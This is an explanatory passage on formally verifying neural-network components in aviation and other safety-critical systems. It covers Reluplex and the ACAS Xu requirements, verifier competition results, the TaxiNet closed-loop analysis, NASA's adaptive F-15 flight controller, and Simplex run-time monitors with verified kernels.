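$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

(They describe the output as always identical to the input. Their equations actually give the absolute value of *x*, which is the same thing only when *x* is not negative.)

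Suppose the requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Each neuron is either on, passing its total through, or off, giving zero. That makes four cases:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 to 1 | *x* |
| off | on | −1 to 0 | −*x* |
| on | on | only 0 | 0 |
| off | off | only 0 | 0 |

In each case, every relation is linear, so the simplex method, a long-established algorithm for linear conditions, can search for a value of *x* that makes *y* greater than 1. It finds none in any of the four cases, which proves that the requirement holds for all infinitely many values of *x*.

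An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, cases. Existing solvers could not reliably handle a network of this size. *DeepSafe* (2017) explains that traditional verification techniques often could not be applied directly to networks, so researchers had been translating the problem into a form that these solvers accept. Katz and colleagues tried this with five solvers, giving each one eight simple questions and four hours per question. Two solvers answered none, two answered two each, and the best answered three. Reluplex, their extension of the simplex method, answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds per question.

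Reluplex is faster because it puts off splitting a neuron into its two cases for as long as it can. Suppose we ask whether *y* can be at least 0.5 when *x* is between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and raises *y* to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it raises $h_1$ to 0.5, which breaks the rule for the first neuron because its input is still zero. It repairs this by raising the input, and therefore *x*, to 0.5. All the values are now consistent, so it has found an answer without splitting either neuron. In the ACAS Xu experiments, it split a neuron only after five such repairs.

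Reluplex also narrows the range of each value as it runs. If *x* is known to be between 0.2 and 1, the first neuron must be on and the second off, so neither needs splitting. Katz and colleagues often found that once Reluplex had split about a tenth of the neurons, the narrowed ranges determined whether each of the others was on or off.

### What Reluplex found

The team checked ten requirements, some on a single network and others on nearly all of them:

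| Requirement, in outline | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is not the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proof, 35 violations | 23 |
| 3. Intruder head-on: not "clear" | 42 | 42 proofs | 8 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: not "clear" | 42 | 42 proofs | 3 |
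| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proof | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Proof | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Violation | 11 |
| 9. Intruder near, after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Proof | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, after "strong left": "clear" | 1 | Proof | 6 |

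In total, there were 130 proofs, 36 violations and 5 timeouts. The violation of the eighth requirement was a real fault, because the network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. Retraining can change every weight, so the proofs for that network would have to be run again.

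The 35 violations of the second requirement led to no correction. The developers decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. This bias explains why a network might prefer another turn to "clear", but it is less obvious why "clear" should come last of all five advisories. The solver found the violations, and people then concluded that the requirement was wrong. The first requirement is also weaker than it looks, because a network can give "clear" a score of at most 1,500 and still choose another advisory with a lower score.

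The seventh requirement, the only one that covers every distance and direction the network accepts, was one of those that timed out. The successful proofs cover smaller regions, and the list doesn't show that these regions together include the encounters that matter. Katz and colleagues report that earlier certification work on the system relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Those tests follow whole flights but check only sampled points, while the proofs cover every point of a region at a single moment.

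Katz and colleagues also tested robustness, meaning that small changes to the inputs do not change the advisory. For a chosen input point *x* and a distance *δ*, a network *N* is robust if

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } |x'_i - x_i| \le \delta \text{ for all } i:\quad N(x') = N(x)$$

Reluplex checked five points on one network. Around three of them, the advisory stayed the same for every *δ* up to 0.1, the largest tested. Around the other two, Reluplex found an input change of 0.05 or less that switched the advisory.

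Rounding error could make any of these results wrong. Reluplex rounds its numbers, as most fast programs do, and the Reluplex paper acknowledges that its safeguards do not guarantee a correct answer.

### Correct advice and avoided collisions

None of the ten requirements is that the aircraft must miss each other. They constrain only the advice, and a collision depends on how both aircraft then move. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues had studied that movement in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They worked from the lookup tables of the airliner version of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend.

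For example, suppose two aircraft at the same height are closing at 1,500 feet per second, and one receives an advisory to climb. If its pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then climbs at 25 feet per second, the aircraft needs 9 seconds to gain 100 feet, during which the gap closes by 13,500 feet. If 100 feet is enough to avoid a collision, the advisory is safe only if it comes when the aircraft are more than 13,500 feet apart.

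Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to establish conditions of this type, under stated assumptions about how the aircraft move. They then compared the advice in the tables with these conditions and found that it conflicted with their safety theorem in some situations.

This matters for the networks because the developers judged them by how well they reproduce a table. A network could copy a bad entry perfectly and still satisfy all ten requirements. Katz and colleagues suggested combining the two kinds of proof, which would link the network's inputs to the distance between the aircraft. The Jeannin study cannot be reused unchanged, because ACAS Xu advises turns instead of climbs.

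### Nine years of faster solvers

Researchers now compare network verifiers at an annual competition, most recently described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026). The competition still includes the ACAS Xu networks, with 186 problems based on the same ten requirements. Each tool gets 116 seconds per problem so that the whole set fits into six hours.

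The leading tools work differently from Reluplex. They calculate upper and lower bounds for each neuron as simple linear expressions, then split cases only where the bounds are too loose. The two-neuron network shows why this helps. On the range from −1 to 1, a straight line lies above each ReLU:

$$h_1 \le \frac{1 + x}{2}, \qquad h_2 \le \frac{1 - x}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = h_1 + h_2 \le 1$$

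Adding the two lines cancels *x* and proves the requirement without checking any of the four cases. The calculation also suits graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once.

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems. These were the results for some of the 13 tools:

| Tool | Problems solved | Share | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
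| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | none listed |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% | 14 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool, entered to show how many problems are easy, and its result suggests that nearly half are. For some sets, though, the proposers chose problems because they were hard for earlier tools. A 94% success rate therefore applies only to this collection and its time limits, and isn't an estimate of the chance of verifying a network from a real aircraft.

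Network size can also be a misleading guide to how much a verification result covers. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, while the largest network in the competition has 138 million. But some of the questions about the larger network concern changes to a single pixel of one photograph, which is far narrower than asking whether an ACAS Xu network ever advises a strong turn.

A verifier's reported violations are easier to check than its proofs. When a tool reports a violation, it must supply the offending input, and anyone can run the network on that input to check. When a tool reports a proof, the organisers usually have no independent way of knowing whether it is right. They count it as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so an error that all the tools share would go unnoticed. Some problems have planted counterexamples or answers known in advance, which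 helps. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

Such proofs would be particularly useful for a tool like Vibecheck, whose creators built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. It came second overall, but its users cannot rely on a programmer having thought through every line.

### A camera in place of five numbers

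*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an airplane on the centreline of a taxiway. The network receives a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the airplane's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses these estimates to steer.

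It is easy to say that the network's estimate of position must be within 1 m of the truth, but the true position is not one of its inputs. The inputs are 216,000 brightness values, so a requirement in the ACAS Xu style would have to specify which combinations of those values show, for example, a centreline 3 m to the left, even when the line is worn, wet, in shadow or half hidden by tyre marks. A formula that did this could find the centreline without the network.

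Researchers have several substitutes for the missing requirement. One is robustness, this time against small changes in pixel brightness. Checking it requires only an image and a limit on the change, not a definition of a centreline. But a network that reported "on the centreline" for every image would be perfectly robust, so engineers also need to know that its answer for the original image was correct. The proof then covers unseen images only if they are almost identical to one that somebody has already checked. It does not cover the effects of fog or a low sun, which change thousands of pixels by large amounts.

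It is hard to prove that a network's answer will survive even small changes to its input. The competition includes image classifiers trained specifically to make such proofs possible. One of them classified 84% of a standard collection of small photographs correctly, but a verifier could prove for only 66% of the photographs that the correct answer would survive every change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57% correctly, and the proof for changes of that size succeeded for 35%. Another set of problems concerns small camera movements, in some cases about a hundredth of a millimetre. For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues could not use the available robustness checks, partly because the network contains a different type of neuron and they had no access to its training data.

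### Requirements on the airplane

Păsăreanu and colleagues instead placed the requirements on the whole loop of camera, network, controller and airplane. Boeing supplied two, based partly on the dimensions of the taxiway:

$$\Box\,(|\mathit{distance}| \le 8\ \mathrm{m}) \qquad\qquad \Box\,(|\mathit{heading}| \le 35^\circ)$$

These requirements are as exact as any for ACAS Xu. They also remove the need to specify how accurate each estimate must be, because an occasional bad estimate does no harm if the controller recovers. The hard part is then building the model, which has to describe how often the network is wrong.

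The group estimated this from 11,108 images with known positions. They sorted the positions into five bands and the headings into three, and counted how the network classified each image. For headings, the results were:

| True heading | Network's estimate: straight | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

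They then replaced the camera and the network with this table and a similar one for position, so that each step of the model draws an estimate at random using the probabilities in the tables. PRISM, an existing model checker for probabilistic systems, could calculate the chance of breaking either requirement. The calculation took less than a tenth of a second for a run of 30 steps, because the model no longer included the network's 24 layers.

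The published probabilities imply that when the airplane is on the centreline and heading straight, the controller makes an unneeded turn 39% of the time. They also imply that the chance that the airplane has left the taxiway or turned too far is about 1% after two steps and about one in six after ten. These figures reflect the model more than Boeing's airplane, because the model has only three headings and a single wrong turn therefore counts as a large change. Within this model, TaxiNet's errors were far too frequent for the control loop to correct them.

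The group also tested a guard that rejects doubtful images. They extracted patterns of neuron values that tended to accompany errors of more than 1 m or 5°, and had the system take another picture whenever such a pattern appeared. About 82% of the images passed. Among those, the share of correct headings rose from 70% to 76%, and the network mistook a right heading for a left one 4.8% of the time, down from 10.7%. Both error probabilities fell, but the improvement was limited because the guard was designed to catch errors larger than 1 m or 5° in a network whose average errors were 1.2 m and 7.9°.

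### What the error rates assume

Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge their main assumption, that the images are representative of those the airplane will encounter and that conditions will not change over time. If all the photographs came from dry days, the calculation would not account for rain.

The model also treats errors at successive steps as independent, but real errors often have a lasting cause, such as a shadow across the taxiway. The network misjudges a right heading 48% of the time, so three independent misjudgements in a row would happen about 11% of the time. If a lasting shadow causes the errors, the figure could be much closer to 48%. The result for the guard depends on the same assumption. In the published version, the system gives up after ten rejected pictures in a row. The chance of this is one in 30 million if rejections are independent, but a dirty lens could cause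 it on any flight. The low chance of giving up therefore follows mainly from assuming independence, though Păsăreanu and colleagues take it as a sign that the guard works well.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark and building a separate table of errors for each group. This accounts for one lasting condition, brightness, but the approach requires someone to think of the condition and have enough images to estimate the errors.

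The network never took a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. The calculation used for accident-free driving shows that the true rate could be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. The error would be serious, because a controller acting on it would usually steer an airplane already pointing left even further left, and in this model one such turn breaks the 35° limit. The group calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but only for runs of up to four steps, and left out errors that had never occurred in the data. They also write that the network doesn't confuse left and right, but their tables show that it did for 8 positions and 211 headings.

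### Images drawn by another network

Another substitute brings back requirements of the ACAS Xu kind. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of competition problems based on a taxiing controller that also works from images. Its designers trained a second network, the generator, to draw taxiway images. The generator takes the airplane's position *p*, its heading *θ* and two numbers *z* that stand for variations in the surroundings. Joined together, the two networks have only these four inputs, and position is one of them. Engineers could now write the requirement that was impossible before, with *G* for the generator and *f* for the estimate of position:

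$$|\,f(G(p, \theta, z)) - p\,| \le 1\ \mathrm{m} \quad\text{for all } z \text{ between } -0.8 \text{ and } 0.8$$

The competition problems follow the same principle but instead require the steering command to stay within a margin of a simple linear approximation. A related set of problems connects a generator of road scenes to a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead.

A proof of this kind covers every image the generator can produce, including many that no camera has taken. It doesn't cover images outside that range. A generator trained on photographs of clear taxiways may be unable to produce images of snow, or of another airplane parked across the line. Someone also has to show that the generated images resemble real ones closely enough, and that standard is as hard to define for a taxiway as the centreline was. The Liverpool group could link an agent's beliefs to the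 facts by assuming accurate sensors. That assumption can't be used here, because the sensor's accuracy is what has to be verified.

### Why reviews and coverage reveal little

Traceability lets reviewers of conventional aviation software follow each requirement to its code and tests, but they can't trace a requirement through a neural network's weights. The code that runs TaxiNet only multiplies and adds numbers, and it would run an untrained network in the same way. A reviewer who confirms that this code is correct still doesn't know how the network handles centrelines. Reading the weights doesn't help either, because none of ACAS Xu's 13,000 weights corresponds on its own to a rule about intruders.

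Structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run, fails for the same reason. One image can run nearly every line of a network's program. Engineers could instead require tests that switch each neuron both on and off. In the two-neuron network, the inputs 1 and −1 do this. They would still do it if training had made the second neuron's contribution three times too large, and the tester would notice the error only by knowing that the output for −1 should be 1, not 3. For ACAS Xu, the tester can look up the correct output in the table. For TaxiNet, someone must have measured the airplane's position when the camera took the picture.

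Counting combinations of neurons would be more thorough, but full coverage would again require testing the 10⁹⁰ cases. Even tests that covered the whole network could miss real-world conditions, since pictures of a snowy taxiway and a dry one might activate the same neurons.

Standard software engineering methods still work on everything around the neural networks. ACAS Xu needs conventional code to choose among its 45 networks, and if that code chose the wrong one, proofs about the right one would not apply. TaxiNet needs code to scale the images and pass them to the network. Reviews and tests are good at finding errors in such code. They can also find mislabelled training images, which would count as errors in TaxiNet's specification if it had one.

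Engineers who say that standard methods fail on neural networks are right about traceability, review and coverage of the learned part, but the claim is weaker for existing analysis tools. The simplex method needed an extension before it could handle ACAS Xu, while PRISM handled TaxiNet's control loop without modification. These tools cannot supply a requirement defined over pixels or guarantee that future images will resemble those in the data.

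### Aviation guidance in 2026

Aviation authorities need an accepted replacement for the missing trail of evidence. A joint committee of SAE, an international standards body, and EUROCAE, a European one, has been working on this since 2019. The committee began with SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which analyses why existing standards cannot be reliably used for such systems. The new standard, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, will cover the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's work programme, gives June 2027 as the target for supporting information and for a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

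Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, is preparing rules in parallel. It published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of its more detailed technical guidance in June 2026. EASA (2026) explained its approach in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. It describes the specifications as a response to the European Union's AI Act and intends to extend them later to other areas of aviation. A second proposal would apply the general framework to the regulations for each area. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that this proposal was due in 2026.

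EASA accepts that it may be hard to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts, as engineers do with conventional software. It therefore also asks for evidence of how developers selected and labelled the data, whether the data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, and how the operator will notice if those conditions change. For TaxiNet, an applicant would have to justify the assumption that the images are representative, but would not be told how many photographs of wet taxiways are enough.

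EASA also says in its paper that a tool may not need official qualification if somebody independently verifies everything it produces, but that it should be qualified if a safety-related activity relies on its output without such a check. Anyone can independently verify a counterexample from a network verifier by running the network on it. A report that no counterexample exists would be harder to verify, unless the tool also produced a proof that another program could check.

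## Adaptive flight control: verifying a monitor and a fallback in place of the learner

The neural networks in NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System kept learning during flight, unlike those in ACAS Xu and TaxiNet. Engineers at the Dryden Flight Research Center installed the system in a heavily modified F-15 fighter to test whether a neural network could help a pilot control a damaged aircraft, an ability Vassev would call self-healing. They could prove little about what the network would learn, so they limited what it could do and kept conventional control software ready to take over.

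### A network that learned in flight

When the pilot moves the stick, the system calculates how a well-behaved aircraft would respond and moves the control surfaces to produce that response. A conventional feedback controller corrects any difference between the intended and the actual motion. The network learns from the differences that remain and adds a correction of its own. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, gives the rule for changing each weight $w_i$, which the system applies 80 times a second:

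$$\Delta w_i = -G\,\bigl(e\,B_i + L\,|e|\,w_i\bigr)\,\Delta t$$

Here *e* is the error signal, $B_i$ is the input that the weight multiplies (such as the angle of attack), and *G* sets the speed of learning. The first term changes the weight in the direction that should reduce the error. The second term pulls the weight back towards zero so that it doesn't grow without limit.

These networks were tiny, with seven weights for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw. A reviewer could read all 23 quickly, but the weights changed during flight, so nobody knew before take-off what their later values would be.

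### Why a check before flight does not cover the learner

Engineers verify even an ordinary flight controller against a model of the aircraft that may be slightly wrong. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby mentions dents, dirt and weight distribution as sources of error. Engineers allow for these errors with stability margins, which measure how much the aircraft or the controller can change before the motion becomes unstable. But a margin applies to only one setting of the controller. Jacklin (2008) explains in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that the usual margins lose their meaning when the controller keeps changing its own settings.

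Airliners avoid this problem with gain scheduling. Engineers work out the controller's settings in advance for many combinations of speed, altitude and configuration, check each one, and store them in a table. A table can't cover every kind of damage, because damage can take infinitely many forms. Even checking every setting the learner might reach would not be enough, because a system that is stable at each of two fixed settings can become unstable if it switches between them at the wrong moments.

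A Lyapunov proof covers the learning itself. Engineers look for a quantity, rather like energy, that never increases while the system runs. Suppose damage makes an aircraft's deviation *x* from its intended attitude grow at an unknown rate *a*. The controller pushes back with strength *k*, and raises *k* for as long as any deviation remains:

$$\dot{x} = (a-k)\,x, \qquad \dot{k} = x^2$$

Now define

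$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(k-a-1)^2, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \dot{V} = (a-k)x^2 + (k-a-1)x^2 = -x^2$$

*V* never increases, so *x* and *k* stay bounded, and the deviation therefore converges to zero. This holds for every constant *a*, and the controller does not need its value.

However, the proof doesn't rule out large deviations before the controller recovers. If *a* is 10 and *k* starts at zero, a deviation of 1° grows to about 10° before the controller overcomes it. Noise is also a problem because *k* can only rise in this example. If noisy sensors keep reporting small deviations, the controller's response keeps getting stronger.

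*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) reports that the F-15's designers had a Lyapunov proof that the error and the weights would stay within bounds. Jacklin objects to such proofs mainly because they don't guarantee how fast the system learns, and an aircraft that recovers too slowly still crashes. Faster learning, however, tends to cause rapid oscillation in noisy conditions. He adds that if damage changes the equations for the aircraft, engineers can no longer conclude anything from the proof. That is too strong for the example above, which covers any constant *a*, but the example assumes that damage changes only a single number and that the controls respond instantly.

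### Limiting what the network could do

Engineers at Dryden put limits on every weight and gave the learning rule dead zones, so that it ignored small errors. They set the dead zones to 120% of the errors they saw when flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator, with no failures simulated.

The network ran on a single research computer with no backup. The worst failure the engineers considered was a hardover, a command that moves a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. The main flight computers therefore monitored the aircraft's speed, altitude, angle and acceleration, and returned control to the conventional software if any of these left its permitted range.

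When Larson and colleagues simulated a hardover in pitch, the monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the sideways acceleration never reached the limit, so the monitor did nothing. The pilot had asked that any disconnection change the acceleration by no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways.

The team then added a second monitor, the floating limiter, which checks the network's commands instead of the aircraft's motion. It keeps a moving window around each command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can follow, but the window moves slowly. A command that keeps changing in one direction soon reaches the edge, where the limiter slows it and stops the learning. If the command is still changing in that direction a tenth of a second later in pitch, or a quarter of a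 second later in roll or yaw, the conventional software takes over. With this monitor, the simulated pitch failure peaked at about 2.3 g.

The engineers tested the limiter by simulating a hardover every half second during each manoeuvre, or 40 times in a 20-second manoeuvre. They wanted airframe loads to stay below 80% of the design limit, to allow for errors in their load model. But the limiter also kept the pilot from pulling the stick back faster than the window moved, and in a few simulations it disconnected a network that had not failed, typically when the simulated damage was greatest.

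Another safeguard was to measure how far the network could be trusted while it was running. Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* describes software that continually calculates an error bar around the network's output. A wide bar is a useful warning, but a narrow one shows only that the network's estimate is precise under the tool's statistical model, not that the aircraft will respond well to it.

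### What happened in the air

For one set of flights, the team made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, responded to the angle of attack. Bosworth reports gain margins, which the table below converts into how far the strength of the pitch control loop could fall before the aircraft became unstable:

| Canard setting (more negative is less stable) | Without learning | With learning |
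|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.00 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.50 | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not yet flown |

The network clearly helped, but each figure in the last column assumes fixed weights. Bosworth calculated the figures using the average weights from a test in which the pilot moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed, but the real weights were still changing. When the pilot repeated the test at −1.50, they changed further and one reached its limit. The control loop was becoming stronger, which could eventually have made the airframe vibrate. The learning rule was designed only to reduce the error and had no measure of stability that could have stopped this.

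The results were more mixed in flights that simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the two horizontal tail surfaces. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that the network generally improved the pitch response and in one case reduced unwanted rolling by about 30%. But for two of the three jam positions, one pilot found that the aircraft oscillated in roll, and he rated precise sideways control at 7. Without the network, he had rated precise control at 4 and 3 for the same two positions.

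Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to a pitch weight that had grown large while a roll weight stayed small. In their model, raising the roll weight restored a normal response. The network never raised it because, even during the oscillation, the roll errors were smaller than the dead zone, which was meant to keep the network from learning too much.

The three jams should have made the aircraft handle in almost the same way, and the other pilot had no oscillation with any of them. The learned weights depended on how each person had flown, so a successful test with one pilot was weak evidence about the next. (The pilots were learning as well. One rated the damaged aircraft at 6 and 5 on his first attempt without the network, and at 3 and 3 when he tried again on a later date.)

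### The gaps in certification

Jacklin compared adaptive controllers with DO-178B, the standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then used for flight software. He divided its guidance into 25 items and judged six of them harder to satisfy for adaptive software:

- performance requirements
- software requirements, including those derived from them
- the verification plan
- test cases and procedures
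- the plan for certification
- the records kept during development

The other 19 items, such as source code, configuration control and problem reports, were no harder than for ordinary software, though Jacklin expected the analysis of failures to be more complex. By this count, standard software engineering covers most of the items, and the gaps affect both writing requirements and checking them. Jacklin acknowledges that some developers think existing methods can satisfy every item. He replies that anyone can write the documents, but the standard has no measure of whether they are adequate, and in 2008 there was no certified adaptive controller to compare them with.

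Later work describes the same obstacles. Rockwell Collins and SIFT, two companies that studied adaptive and intelligent software for civil aviation, point out that certification assumes engineers can completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues want analysis methods for nonlinear systems that are as good as those for linear ones. A study published by the FAA, covering both DO-178B and its successor, found that aviation had so far made limited use of adaptive software.

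If engineers cannot prove that the controller is reliable in all conditions, Jacklin sees only two options. They can require less of the controller, so that there is less to verify, or they can monitor it while it operates.

### Simplex

Kathleen Fisher, a program manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, recommended the second approach to Muehlhauser. In a Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system. A monitor checks that the system stays within a safety envelope and, if it seems about to leave, transfers control to a basic controller. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the basic controller and the switching code, but not the complex controller. Fisher considered this verification within reach of existing technology. Klein recommended the same design to Muehlhauser and suggested that the basic controller on an aircraft might fly the aircraft home or land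 it in a free spot.

The argument depends on a set of recoverable states, *R*, from which the basic controller can always keep the system safe. Each part then has its own requirement:

| Part | What engineers must show |
|---|---|
| Complex controller | Nothing about its decisions |
| Basic controller | Starting anywhere in *R*, it keeps the system safe |
| Monitor | It leaves the complex controller in charge only if no command could take the system out of *R* before the next check |
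| Switch | The basic controller gets control in time, and the complex one cannot prevent it |
| Sensors and model | The measurements and the assumed performance are accurate enough |

The monitor's requirement in symbols is

$$\mathit{permit}(s) \rightarrow \forall u\;\ \mathit{next}(s,u) \in R$$

where *s* is the present state and *u* is any command the complex controller could give. If the system starts in *R*, it is still in *R* at the next check, and so on for as long as the monitor permits. (The engineers must also rule out an accident between checks.) When the monitor refuses, the system is still in *R*, so the basic controller can keep it safe. The argument makes no assumption about how the complex controller chooses *u*, so the controller can learn, or receive a software update, without invalidating the proof.

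The F-15 had broadly the same arrangement. Its first monitor failed the requirement in the table because, by the time the aircraft reached 6 g, the conventional software could no longer keep the acceleration within the pilot's limit. The floating limiter acted earlier, but the engineers chose its settings by simulation and did not prove that it always acted early enough.

### A drone near a boundary

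Suppose a drone must never cross the edge of a field. Its speed is capped at 15 m/s, the monitor checks its position every 0.2 s, and it can brake at 3 m/s². If the monitor lets it continue, it may fly another 3 m before the next check, and it then needs room to stop:

$$15 \times 0.2 + \frac{15^2}{2\times 3} = 3 + 37.5 = 40.5\ \mathrm{m}$$

The monitor must therefore make the drone brake once it is within 40.5 m of the edge. With that rule, a theorem prover can show that the drone never leaves the field, even if the complex controller flies it toward the edge at full speed.

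Suppose a tailwind reduces the braking to 2 m/s². The drone then needs 3 + 56.25 = 59.25 m to stop. In the worst case it crosses the edge at 8.7 m/s and stops almost 19 m beyond it. The assumed braking was wrong, although the proof was correct and the monitor and the switch worked as specified. A car with worn tyres can likewise hit the vehicle ahead despite a correct proof of its following distance. The same wind might also push the drone above 15 m/s, so the speed cap is another assumption that needs justifying.

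Engineers could assume the weaker braking from the start, but the monitor would then intervene more often. In a field 100 m square, a drone that must stay 40.5 m from every edge can use only a 19 m by 19 m square, less than 4% of the field, and if the required distance is 59.25 m, it cannot fly there at all.

A better monitor would use the drone's actual speed. At 5 m/s, a drone that can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s² travels at most 1.06 m before the next check and reaches at most 5.6 m/s. It then needs up to 5.23 m to stop, for a total of about 6.3 m. At that starting speed, the drone could use about 76% of the field. This monitor is slightly harder to verify, and it depends on a correct speed reading and on the acceleration limit.

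### Ground-collision avoidance in service

A monitor of this kind already protects human pilots. The US Air Force began fitting an automatic ground-collision avoidance system to its F-16 fighters in 2014, after flight tests in which Dryden took part. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover at once, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When there is barely enough room left to recover, the system rolls the aircraft level, pulls up at about 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot takes the place of the complex controller, and nobody has to verify what the pilot will do.

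The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credit the system with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness in hard turns. This is good evidence that a monitor and a simple recovery can work in service, but it doesn't show how often the system might fail to act. The system also depends on the stored map, which may not show a new mast.

In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard practice for this kind of design, which it calls run-time assurance. The standard first covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to other aircraft systems that contain complex functions. It gives developers a recognised way to organise the evidence, but they still have to show that the recovery works for their own aircraft.

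### Keeping the parts separate

The proof about the drone fails if the complex controller can overwrite the monitor's memory or use up all the processor's time. Klein proposes building on seL4, the small operating-system core, or kernel, that his team had verified. It has about 10,000 lines of code, compared with a few million in Linux. He explained to Muehlhauser that if the kernel keeps two components apart, neither can influence the other, and engineers can verify each one alone. His team later used the kernel's specification, which is much simpler than its code, to prove that seL4 protects data integrity. That proof took a twentieth of the effort of the original one.

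DARPA's HACMS programme, which Kathleen Fisher managed, used seL4 and other verified software in experimental vehicles, including a small quadcopter and an unmanned helicopter. DARPA hired specialists to attack the vehicles. Even when the attackers started with control of a less critical part of the software, such as the camera software, they could not reach the flight controls. This result supports the requirement on the switch, because a faulty learner is no more able to break out of its compartment than a hostile program is. The attacks tested only what the attackers tried, so the broader evidence comes from the proofs.

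Separation does not protect the monitor from false measurements. Johann Schumann told Muehlhauser that attackers can spoof unmanned aircraft, for instance by sending false position signals. If the monitor receives a false position in the middle of the field, it will let the drone fly over the edge.

### When the fallback is not safe

Klein warned that Simplex "doesn't work for everything", and the F-15 shows why. The network was meant to help when damage made the conventional software inadequate, but that same software was the fallback. At the most extreme canard setting, the aircraft was almost unstable without the network. If the damage had been slightly worse, the conventional software could not have stabilised the aircraft after a faulty network was disconnected, and *R* would have been empty. The test team avoided this by first flying each canard setting without the network to confirm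 that the fallback could control the aircraft, but nobody can make that check before real damage occurs.

Whether a fallback is safe can also depend on where the system is. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) describes a delivery drone that must land immediately if it loses its radio connection. This rarely happens in a suburb, but buildings in a city block the signal more often, and the drone may land on a delivery robot. One solution is to let it land only in marked zones on rooftops, but it then needs to reach a roof without a connection.

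The monitor can also switch to the fallback needlessly. If the drone's monitor raises a false alarm on one check in 10,000, at five checks a second it interrupts the flight about every 33 minutes. A delivery drone that keeps turning back satisfies its safety requirement but completes few deliveries. Simplex removes the need to verify the complex controller for safety but doesn't show that it does its job, so engineers also need a requirement on how often the monitor may interrupt, and have to test the controller against it.

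Leahy and colleagues also object that a monitor can detect a problem but cannot decide what to do about it. In their example, a car with weakened brakes could brake earlier, stop altogether, or drive only in less hazardous conditions. Similarly, the drone in the wind could start braking 59.25 m from the edge, keep the 40.5 m limit and slow to about 12.3 m/s, or land. All three keep it inside the field, provided it has room to land. Which is best depends on what the drone is carrying and who is waiting for it, so somebody has to write a requirement for choosing among the options before engineers can verify the choice.

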